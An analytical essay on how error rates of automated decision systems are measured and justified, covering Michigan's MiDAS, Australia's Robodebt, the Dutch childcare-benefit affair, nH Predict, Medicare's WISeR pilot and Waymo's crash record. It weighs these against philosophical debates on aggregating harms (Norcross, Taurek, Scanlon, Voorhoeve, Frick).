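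The success rate of appeals can mislead in the other direction. If another 100 people appeal against correct refusals and lose, 200 of the 300 appeals succeed, or 67%. This is far above 20% because, in this example, people with good cases are more likely to appeal.

Savings are an even worse measure, because a wrongful refusal saves as much as a correct one. The agency would count $100 million in savings, repay $200,000 after appeals and report $99.8 million, of which $19.8 million is owed to claimants.

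In practice, the gap between the share of refusals that are wrong and the share corrected on appeal can be nearly as wide. In 2018, the inspector general of the US health department reported on Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare. Patients and providers had appealed only about 1% of refusals, and the plans had reversed 75% of those, so appeals had corrected about 0.75% of all refusals. In 2022, the inspector general reported that experts had checked a sample of refused requests for advance approval and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. The two studies covered different years and somewhat different refusals, but that can hardly account for a 17-fold difference.

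### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud. It applied fixed rules, not machine learning. When a claimant's reports didn't match an employer's wage records, MiDAS sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that people stopped checking once they had found work. If the claimant didn't reply in time, the software could issue a fraud finding without any staff seeing the case. The claimant then had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

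MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some that the computer had decided alone and found that 93% were wrong. The agency then turned to cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017, it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5% (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)). Evidently, many mistakes occurred even when staff were involved.

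In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would appear to have worked in March. Federal officials later disallowed the practice, and the agency then reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages. Many employers did not, so some of the reversals may reflect missing evidence rather than innocence. The 93% is also a share of fraud findings only, and most of the claims that MiDAS handled never led to an accusation.

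Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone chose a 93% error rate, or measured it before claimants' lawyers and local reporters put pressure on the agency. The agency did have an apparent sign of success in its penalty income, which reportedly rose from about $3 million to $69 million in a little over a year.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that a state audit in April 2016 found the agency still needed to explain better why it was accusing people. Officials responded to criticism mostly by pointing to reforms. A later director, Dale (2023), cited the 93% figure herself when defending her record, and blamed a system that an earlier governor had introduced.

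According to Bridge Michigan, 40,000 people were wrongly flagged. By August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. Refunds can't undo a bankruptcy or an eviction that happened in the meantime.

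### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's government made the same mistake with averages on a larger scale. From 2015, it compared the fortnightly income declared by people on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. If a person could not supply payslips to explain a difference, the scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

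Suppose a graduate earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June, correctly declaring no income. Averaging her earnings over the tax year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits, and she receives a demand for money she does not owe. The averaging calculation, which used no machine learning, mostly overstated people's income while they were on benefits, because people tend to claim when they are earning less than usual. The errors therefore did not cancel out across cases.

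*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry, reports that the government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The government had justified the scheme on the grounds that it would recover money. Ministers and officials said that averaging had been used for decades and that the first letters merely asked people to explain a discrepancy. In January 2017, the social services minister, Christian Porter, pointed out that 169,000 letters had produced only 276 complaints, a rate of 0.16%.

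That rate had the same defect as the 0.2% in the appeals example. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that disability, disadvantage or distress kept some people from answering the letters. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the government kept using it in other people's cases until 2019, when it conceded in a Federal Court test case that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

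A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. It found that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. Officials therefore had reason to expect errors, although nobody had set a rate. There is still no reliable figure for how many debts were too high. Every debt based only on averaging was unlawful, but some of the people who were issued one had been overpaid.

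In 2020, the government settled a class action, reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and apologised (APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024)). The settlement included A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds. In September 2025, after the royal commission's evidence had reopened the case, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

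Machine learning contributed to the harm in the Netherlands, though other decisions caused much of it. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past applications to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that foreign nationality raised an applicant's risk score, and that staff who received a flagged file were not told why it was flagged.

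The usual cause of families' ruin was an all-or-nothing rule that officials applied after a check. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. A parent who received €10,000 and could not prove a €200 contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. The authority also investigated childcare agencies it suspected of fraud and stopped benefits for their customers as a group, without first establishing what each family had done.

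These group investigations came closest to having a chosen error rate. The parliamentary inquiry that published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020 heard evidence of a working assumption that 80% of the parents under suspicion were at fault and 20% were not. By the threshold formula, stopping benefits at an 80% probability of fault makes sense only if wronging an innocent family is no more than four times as bad as paying a fraudulent one. But the 80% was only an assumption, so the true share of innocent families could have been much higher.

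Appeals could not have revealed the problem even if every parent had appealed, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A family treated unjustly could still lose its case. The affair came to light through a lawyer for some of the parents, the national ombudsman, two persistent members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws. Officials said the law left them no discretion. The inquiry also blamed parliament for demanding a hard line on fraud and the courts for approving it.

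The government resigned in January 2021 and offered each victim at least €30,000. It first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. Nearly 70,000 people later applied for redress, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. The share of applicants recognised as victims is not the system's error rate, because people chose whether to apply and nobody has re-examined all the original decisions.

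### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute in health insurance concerns nH Predict, a model that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans. Patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that the companies used the model to deny care in breach of their insurance contracts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026).

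The complaint alleges that patients won more than 90% of their appeals, that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed, and that UnitedHealth relied on so few people appealing. No court has tested those figures. If both are right, and the 0.2% is a share of refusals, about 0.18% of refusals were overturned on appeal and 0.02% were upheld. It is unknown how many of the other 99.8% were wrong. The often-repeated claim that the model has a "90% error rate" assumes that people who never appealed had cases as strong as those who did.

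UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and says its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's insurance plan. In court it has raised 23 defences, according to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), including exhaustion, the argument that patients should have gone through the available appeals before suing.

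An outside report makes the allegation more plausible but does not prove it. In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS had denied requests for post-hospital care at disproportionately high rates, according to CEPR, a Washington think tank. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase does not show whether errors also rose or what part nH Predict played.

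UnitedHealthcare stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions (Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*), so to win on the surviving claims, the plaintiffs have to show that the model took their place. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its documents on nH Predict, along with performance and pay records for the staff who handled these cases (Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). Those records could show whether the company rewarded staff for following the model's predictions, and whether anyone there knew how often the predictions were wrong.

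In May the court reset the timetable for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on regulators' approval of its prices. The patients have received no redress through the case.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval in advance. On 1 January 2026, it began requiring approval for more than a dozen services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Six private companies review the requests with the help of AI, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays them a share of the spending they prevent.

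CMS had reason to look for waste. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that Medicare's average spending on each use of a skin substitute, a covering for chronic wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of all spending on the services in the pilot. But KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* reports that a separate change to prices should cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90% in 2026. That would leave much less for the contractors to save.

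The companies can keep up to 20% of the savings, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for the programme's records. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, gives the maximum as 25% and reports that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

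CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out the safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits the companies' decisions. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the company's expense. If a resubmission or an appeal succeeds, the company loses its payment for that refusal.

The strength of these safeguards depends on how many people challenge refusals. Suppose a company earns $200 for refusing a $1,000 procedure and nothing for approving it, and a second review costs it $50. If doctors get a share s of its wrongful refusals reversed, the company earns an average of 200 × (1 − s) − 50 × s dollars on each one. Wrongful refusals are therefore profitable until doctors get 80% of them reversed. Unlimited resubmission makes a high reversal rate more likely than formal appeals alone would, but the company still keeps its $200 when a patient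 gives up.

Low quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5% to 10%, according to EFF (2026), but that penalty can still matter if it applies to everything the company earns. A company earning $200 for each of 10,000 correct refusals would lose $200,000 from a 10% cut, as much as it would gain from 1,000 wrongful refusals that nobody challenged. Whether the penalty is enough to deter wrongful refusals depends on how reliably CMS's audits find them.

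The first months went badly. Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". CMS also told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days when the limit was three. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. In Ohio, Innovaccer warned before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready, which risked paying for the waste the pilot was meant to stop.

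None of this establishes an error rate, because CMS chose services that it suspected of being wasteful and some refusals may only reflect missing paperwork. A count of wrongful refusals would also miss the harm done by delay, because it leaves out patients who wait in pain for two months and are then correctly approved. Hospitals in Washington said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

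Other patients may never ask for treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, the use of steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% in the pilot states relative to the rest of the country, and the use of the other services fell by 19.5%. The study's lead researcher, Hannah Neprash, said she could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. If doctors stopped offering a treatment, those cases would not appear in audits of refusals or counts of appeals.

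Unlike the agencies behind MiDAS and Robodebt, CMS planned from the start to measure accuracy, and it decided how much a contractor would lose for being inaccurate. In June 2026, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked CMS for each state's approval, refusal and appeal rates. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A House committee had approved a bill to cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that kept the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

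## Whether small gains to many can justify serious harm to a few

Even an agency that knew exactly how many people it wrongly refused would have to decide whether the gains to everyone else justified the harm to them. In large systems, each person often gains very little, but the total can be large. If a change saves a billion people one second a day, it saves about 32 years every day. Over a year, that adds up to about 11,600 years, or about 145 lives of 80 years each. If the same change also killed one person a year, it is not obvious that anyone may weigh the time saved against that death.

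Steve Jobs reportedly used this arithmetic to persuade Apple's engineers to shorten the Macintosh's start-up time. According to a Folklore.org story retold by MacTrast, he multiplied ten seconds by five million daily users and said that a year of such savings would save a dozen lives. The total would be about 580 years, or seven lifetimes (eleven if only waking hours count). The engineers found the pitch funny and doubted that it had much effect, though they cut more than ten seconds.

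Jobs only had to show that a faster Macintosh would save worthwhile time, because the change wouldn't kill anyone. Weighing saved time against a death requires stronger assumptions. Waiting a second for a computer is less bad than losing a second of life, because the person can still think or drink coffee, and a single spare second may be too short to use. But even if a second of waiting is only a hundredth as bad as a lost second of life, saving a billion users one second a day gains the equivalent of about one and a half lives a year. The harder question is whether gains to different people can be added together at all.

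### Norcross's argument from headaches

According to *full aggregation*, enough small benefits to different people can outweigh any harm to one person. The philosopher Alastair Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends a striking version of this on behalf of consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their outcomes. He argues that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to spare a large enough number of people a mild headache. His argument has three premises:

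1. For every harm worse than a mild headache, there is a slightly milder harm that would be worse overall if enough people suffered it. Many sprained ankles, for example, are worse than one broken ankle.
2. A finite number of such steps leads from a death down to a mild headache.
3. "Worse than" is transitive, so if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C.

It follows that some number of headaches is worse than a death, but the argument leaves that number open. Suppose there are six steps from death to headache. If each step requires ten times as many victims, a million headaches balance one death. If each requires a thousand times as many, the number is 10^18, or more than 100 million headaches for every person alive. Someone could therefore accept Norcross's conclusion and still oppose letting anyone die to prevent headaches in every case that will ever arise.

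*Headaches, lives and value* (Dorsey, 2009) holds that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life. Anyone who agrees while keeping transitivity must find a point in the chain of progressively milder harms, from death to headaches, where one harm is worse than any number of the next. If that harm is death, one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe, which Norcross doubts anybody seriously believes. If it is a lesser injury, it must be worse than any number of only slightly milder injuries, and it is hard to think of a plausible candidate.

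Giving up transitivity instead creates the same problem as the self-torturer's circular preferences. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion mild headaches. Each option is worse than one of the others, so whichever the driver chooses, there was a better one.

Norcross also argues that most people already accept deaths for the sake of convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would very probably save many American lives each year, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. He considers eight possible differences between this case and killing someone to cure headaches, and rejects them all.

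One difference is that speed limits have *statistical victims*, people whom a policy will predictably harm although nobody can say who they will be. Norcross replies with the example of a governor who learns that a handful of people have survived a disaster in New York and drops a hydrogen bomb on the city to kill them. Not knowing who the survivors are does not make the governor's act any better. A second difference is that drivers accept the risk, though children and pedestrians may not, and pollution from faster cars kills people who never go near a road. A third is that the government only lets people die. Norcross answers that letting a baby drown in order to deliver a headache cure on time seems about as bad as killing someone for the same purpose.

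His replies are good, but the benefits in the example are not all trivial. Faster roads also get patients to hospital and workers to better jobs. Most people who face the extra danger also get the shorter journeys, so they could accept the higher limit for their own sake, without adding up the minutes other people save. That justification differs from full aggregation, and some opponents of aggregation have adopted it.

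### Taurek's coin and Scanlon's transmitter room

The best-known attack on adding up harms is *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), by the American philosopher John Taurek. He imagines someone with a supply of a drug. One patient will die without all of it, and five others will each die without a fifth of it. Taurek denies that the owner has to save the five, and says he would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. He argues that nobody would suffer five deaths, since each of the six stands to lose only their own life.

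C. S. Lewis made a similar point about two people with toothache in the same room. Each has a pain of a certain intensity, but nobody has a pain twice as intense, so "there is no such thing as a sum of suffering" (quoted by Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*). Nobody feels the combined pain, but that alone doesn't show that two toothaches are no worse than one. Nobody experiences the average height of a population either, and it can still matter. A critic would also have to explain why the badness of an outcome must be something that a single person feels.

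Parfit (1978) reconstructs another of Taurek's arguments in *Innumerate Ethics*. A woman may save her own arm rather than a stranger's life. Taurek inferred that a bystander may also save the woman's arm rather than the stranger's life, since what people owe to strangers shouldn't depend on how much they would lose themselves. Parfit replies that the woman's permission comes from the special concern people may have for themselves, and the bystander's own arm is not at stake.

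Few philosophers would toss a coin to decide between saving one life and saving a million. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a less extreme form of *anti-aggregation*, the view that small harms to different people never add up to outweigh a serious harm to one. In his example, equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has another hour to run. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue Jones immediately, however many people are watching.

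Scanlon's explanation is *contractualism*, the theory that an act is right if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object to a principle only on their own behalf. Jones can object to an hour of agony, whereas each viewer can object only to missing 15 minutes of football. No viewer can add the others' disappointment to his own, so Jones has the strongest complaint and should be spared the agony. When the strongest complaints on each side are equal, Scanlon lets the number of people on each side decide, so he would save five lives rather than one.

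Scanlon's view works well for the transmitter room case but has strange implications when the harms are closer in severity. If a city must choose between preventing one person from breaking both legs and preventing a million people from breaking one leg each, the single person has the strongest complaint, so on a strict reading the city should let the million people each break a leg.

### Adding only harms of comparable seriousness

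*Partial aggregation* is meant to fit both cases. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) says many people think it right to save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but wrong to let someone die to spare any number of people a very minor harm. He proposes counting a person's claim only if it is serious enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side, and then adding up the claims that count. On this view, the broken legs count against two broken legs, but the viewers' disappointment doesn't count against Jones's shocks.

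Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, proposes deciding which claims are relevant by imagining the person with the smaller claim choosing between her own claim and the larger one. Most people could sympathise with a woman who saved herself from paralysis rather than a stranger from death, but not with one who let him die to cure her own headache. The test is less clear for intermediate harms, and reasonable people may disagree about someone who would let the stranger die to keep a finger. Mann (2026), who defends this approach in a thesis, notes that it keeps both common intuitions.

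However, this view's verdicts can be circular. At every step of Norcross's chain, the two harms are close enough in severity to count against each other, so the milder harm to more people outweighs the more serious harm to fewer. But headaches don't count at all against a death, so the death outweighs any number of headaches. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve has not solved the problems this circularity causes.

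Joe Horton's objection in *Always Aggregate* (2018) concerns what happens when choices are combined. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* explains it with a hospital example similar to this one. Suppose one death counts as much as two cases of paraplegia, four lost limbs or eight lost fingers, but lost fingers are too minor to count against a life.

| The hospital can save | or | Verdict |
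|---|---|---|
| 1 person from death | 5 people from losing a limb | Save the 5 limbs |
| 100 people from paraplegia | 1,000 people from losing a finger | Save the 1,000 fingers |
| The 1 and the 100 together | The 5 and the 1,000 together | Disputed |

Saving the limbs and fingers in the combined choice too creates a different problem. Faced with only the dying patient and the 1,000 fingers, the hospital would save the patient. But if 100 cases of paraplegia were added to his side and five lost limbs to the other, it would abandon him, even though the harm added to his side is far greater. If the hospital instead saves the dying patient and the paraplegics, it reverses both verdicts it reached when the choices were separate, although no patient's needs have changed.

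Hart thinks the abandonment would be fatal to partial aggregation, but that a good version can avoid it by first comparing the claims closest in strength. The 100 cases of paraplegia then cancel the five lost limbs, leaving a death against fingers, which don't count against a death. Any version must reverse the separate verdicts, and Hart argues that this is acceptable because combining the groups changes what each claim is weighed against. The fingers are now weighed against a death instead of paraplegia, with which they could compete.

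Horton makes the reversal look absurd by imagining two pairs of buttons. A rescuer with long arms can press one button in each pair at the same time, so she faces the combined choice. A rescuer with slightly shorter arms has to press them one after the other, so she saves different people. Hart replies that the choices are separate if a rescuer can make either one without restricting the other, and combined if she can't, regardless of timing.

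This reply resolves the arms example, but the verdict could still depend on how a decision-maker groups the choices. A manager who releases 200 changes as a single yearly update, to be accepted or rejected as a whole, could get a different verdict from one who decides on each change separately. Partial aggregation needs an account of when such bundling is legitimate.

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses risky choices to argue that no partially aggregative view can be adequate. Wu replies in *Aggregation and Reductio* that the same problem arises without risk. Wu argues that it comes from requiring choices made at different times to fit together in ways that a partial aggregationist has reason to reject.

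### Frick's vaccines and trapped miner

Scanlon's theory compares people's complaints, which can be measured in two ways when a policy is risky. A person's *ex ante* complaint depends on the prospects the policy gives her beforehand, while her *ex post* complaint depends on what actually happens to her. Johann Frick defends the ex ante approach in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015).

Rüger sets out an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Ex post contractualists judge the choice by its outcome. Because a child who dies has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, they choose the first vaccine for all million children.

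Frick thinks that is a mistake, and asks what would be best for one child considered alone. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for her and the safe one 8. Anyone who cared only about that child would choose the risky vaccine. The same is true of each of the million children, so the choice can be justified to each without adding up their gains.

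A third vaccine would cure 999,000 children but not the other 1,000, whose genes make it useless. If doctors know which children those are, Frick rejects it, even though the expected number of deaths is the same as with the risky vaccine. His reason is that the doctors can't tell a child who will die that the vaccine was ever in her interest.

Frick also defends giving priority to some identified victims. In one case, a miner called Jones will die unless his employer pays for a costly rescue. The same money would cut 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because he faces certain death and nobody else can complain of more than two extra percentage points of risk. As Rüger points out, this favours Jones because his claim is stronger, not because anyone knows his name. Frick concedes that the reasoning goes too far if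 there are 1,000 other miners and rescuing Jones means about 20 more of them will die. At some number he would bring in a separate concern for total loss of life, which leaves opponents of aggregation with a much narrower position to defend.

The miner's case also suggests which step to reject in another argument for full aggregation. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, says it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since that risk would kill about five. It also seems better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a day-long headache. So one death is better than five million headaches. But each person can choose to accept a tiny risk to avoid her own headache, whereas the one person who dies gets nothing in return. Frick could agree that the risk is better than the headaches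 and still refuse to sacrifice a known person to spare others that risk.

Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante approach depends too heavily on ignorance. A villain puts 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is fragile. He can either shoot dead the hostage in the fragile box or shoot at the other 25, who would survive with disfigurements that lower the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that a woman called Zeta is in the fragile box, a contractualist spares her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the fragile one. Each then has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots the person in that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so the killing is permissible on Frick's theory. Hiding who is in the fragile box changes the verdict, although one person still dies to spare the others a much smaller harm.

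A defender of Frick could answer that every hostage would ask for that choice. The objection still has force, because one of them is already in the fragile box and would be wrong about her own interests. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a complaint only for real chance, not for ignorance about who will be hurt. That would protect the hostage in the opaque box. It would also protect many people from automated systems, because if a program always gives the same output for the same input, its result is fixed once a claimant's data are on file.

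Scanlon originally took the ex post approach but later changed his mind, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article. Others want to keep part of each approach. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under.

### Ten deaths among ten million people

Suppose an operator launches a feature that gives ten million people a small benefit, worth $20 to each, and exposes each of them to a one-in-a-million risk of death. About ten will die, and the chance that nobody does is roughly 1 in 22,000. At the US Department of Transportation's 2023 value of a statistical life, the risk costs each person about $13.

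The total benefit is then $200 million and the total cost about $130 million, so the launch is permissible under full aggregation. Some smaller benefits would not be enough. If the feature saved each person only one second a day for a year, the ten million people would gain about 116 years in total, while ten people with 40 years left to live would lose 400. Even if waiting were as bad as losing the same amount of life, the feature would have to save each person about three and a half seconds a day to offset that loss.

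Under the other views, the answer depends on when complaints are measured and who bears the risk. The table compares three ways of distributing ten expected deaths: spread evenly across all ten million people, concentrated on 1,000 people who each face a 1% risk, or certain to fall on ten known people. In each case, all ten million get the $20 benefit.

| View | Equal risk for all | Risk falls on 1,000 people | Ten known people will die |
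|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Anti- or partial aggregation, ex post | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Anti- or partial aggregation, ex ante | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |

Partial aggregation has the same implication as anti-aggregation here because a $20 benefit is too small to count against a death. Their implications would differ if the feature prevented many cases of paralysis instead.

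Under full aggregation, an operator may set a tolerated loss rate of, say, one death in a million users if the benefits exceed the harm, but should still pay for any precaution that is worth more than it costs. It makes no difference who dies, unless the operator also gives weight to fairness.

Ex ante contractualism requires a policy to be justifiable to each person given their own risk of harm, so a low average risk is not enough. The travel insurer's missing explanation box harmed 1 claimant in 1,000 on average. If the 3,000 people harmed all came from a group of 60,000 who had changed their names, the rate for that group was 1 in 20, and saving a few minutes would hardly make up for it. Frick allows an operator to remain ignorant of who is at risk when finding out would be too burdensome, but an insurer that could find out by searching its own records would not have that excuse. Robodebt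 fails the contractualist test more clearly, because people on benefits bore the risk of a false debt while the government kept the money.

The approach also doesn't support treating a one-in-a-million risk as too small to need justifying. Two hundred features that each carried this risk would together expose each user to a risk of about 1 in 5,000. If they did so within a year, that would be twice the level that Britain's safety regulator treats as unacceptable for the public. Each feature therefore has to offer its users enough benefit to justify the risk it adds.

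The ex ante view's treatment of the people who die is less satisfying. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that it cannot explain why victims of a justified risk are owed compensation. If the launch was in everyone's interest, the operator has given the victim's family the only justification the theory requires. Someone who looks at outcomes can say that the family has lost far more than anyone else and has a claim on those who gained.

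But judging only by outcomes is very strict. An operator would have to reject any loss rate that makes a death somewhere nearly certain in return for small benefits. The same reasoning seems to rule out holiday flights, since planes occasionally crash into people on the ground. Defenders can make the view less strict by also giving weight to total well-being, as Frick does in the large mine case. Rüger grants that they are as entitled to do this as he is, but doubts that a theory is worth much if other considerations must be added whenever its answers look wrong.

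The views agree more often than the table suggests. If the benefit is worth only $5 to each person, they all forbid the launch, because everyone's prospects get worse, the total is negative and ten people die so that others can gain very little. They also all forbid it if the operator could prevent the deaths at almost no cost and keep the benefit. They all permit a system that lowers everyone's risk from three in a million to one in a million, so that about ten people die instead of 30. An ex post contractualist can accept this because the strongest complaint on each side is a death, and when the strongest complaints are equal, the view can favour the option with fewer deaths.

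This last agreement depends on everyone's risk going down. If the ten remaining deaths were all among 1,000 people who had previously been safe, full aggregation would still permit the system, and so would an ex post contractualist who lets numbers break ties. Frick's approach would forbid it, because each of the 1,000 would face a new 1% risk of death so that everyone else could avoid a risk of three in a million.

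## The argument that the system makes fewer errors than people

A system that lowers everyone's risk of death from three in a million to one in a million is easy to justify, even though it still kills people. Operators often defend their error rates by claiming that their own system is of this kind. The argument has three premises:

1. Whoever makes these decisions, some will be wrong.
2. The system makes fewer errors than the people it replaces.
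3. It is permissible to use whichever method makes fewer errors, and if the errors are serious it may be wrong not to.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second needs evidence, and the best evidence comes from driverless taxis. The third is the weakest, because fewer errors can still hurt different people, or the same people repeatedly.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison of its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. It covers 127 million miles that the cars drove without a human driver up to September 2025. The human figures come from the same four counties and are weighted to match where and when Waymo drives.

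| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with people's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% |

The weighting makes Waymo compare better with human drivers. People crash more in dense areas and late at night, and Waymo's cars spend more time driving in those conditions, so the weighting raised the human crash rates by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71. Even without the largest of those adjustments, Waymo's injury-crash rate would be about 69% lower than the human rate (0.18 × 1.71 ≈ 0.31).

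The researchers work for Waymo, which is a good reason to want an outside check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, published one in July 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, compared with an estimated 200 or so for human drivers. Its crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. Injury crashes were 81% lower overall, almost the same as in Waymo's own study.

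IIHS still relied on Waymo's mileage figures, and its researchers judged from written reports which crashes a person would have reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so there are fewer people to get hurt. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, since Waymo also reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026.

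The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo says in *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) that fatal crashes are still too rare to compare directly. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, none of which appeared to be the Waymo's fault. Waymo's rivals don't publish their mileage, so there is no comparable evidence for them.

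### Errors that crash rates leave out

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, began investigating Waymos that had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. But according to NHTSA, most of the incidents it identified happened after the date of the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into 2,895 vehicles, in November 2026.

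Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that in one of these incidents, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

Nobody was hurt, so the incident doesn't affect Waymo's injury rate. Streetsblog SF (2026) makes the same complaint about cars that stop in bike lanes or block emergency vehicles. Human drivers do these things too, but nobody has counted how often per mile, so it is impossible to say whether they do them more often than the automated cars.

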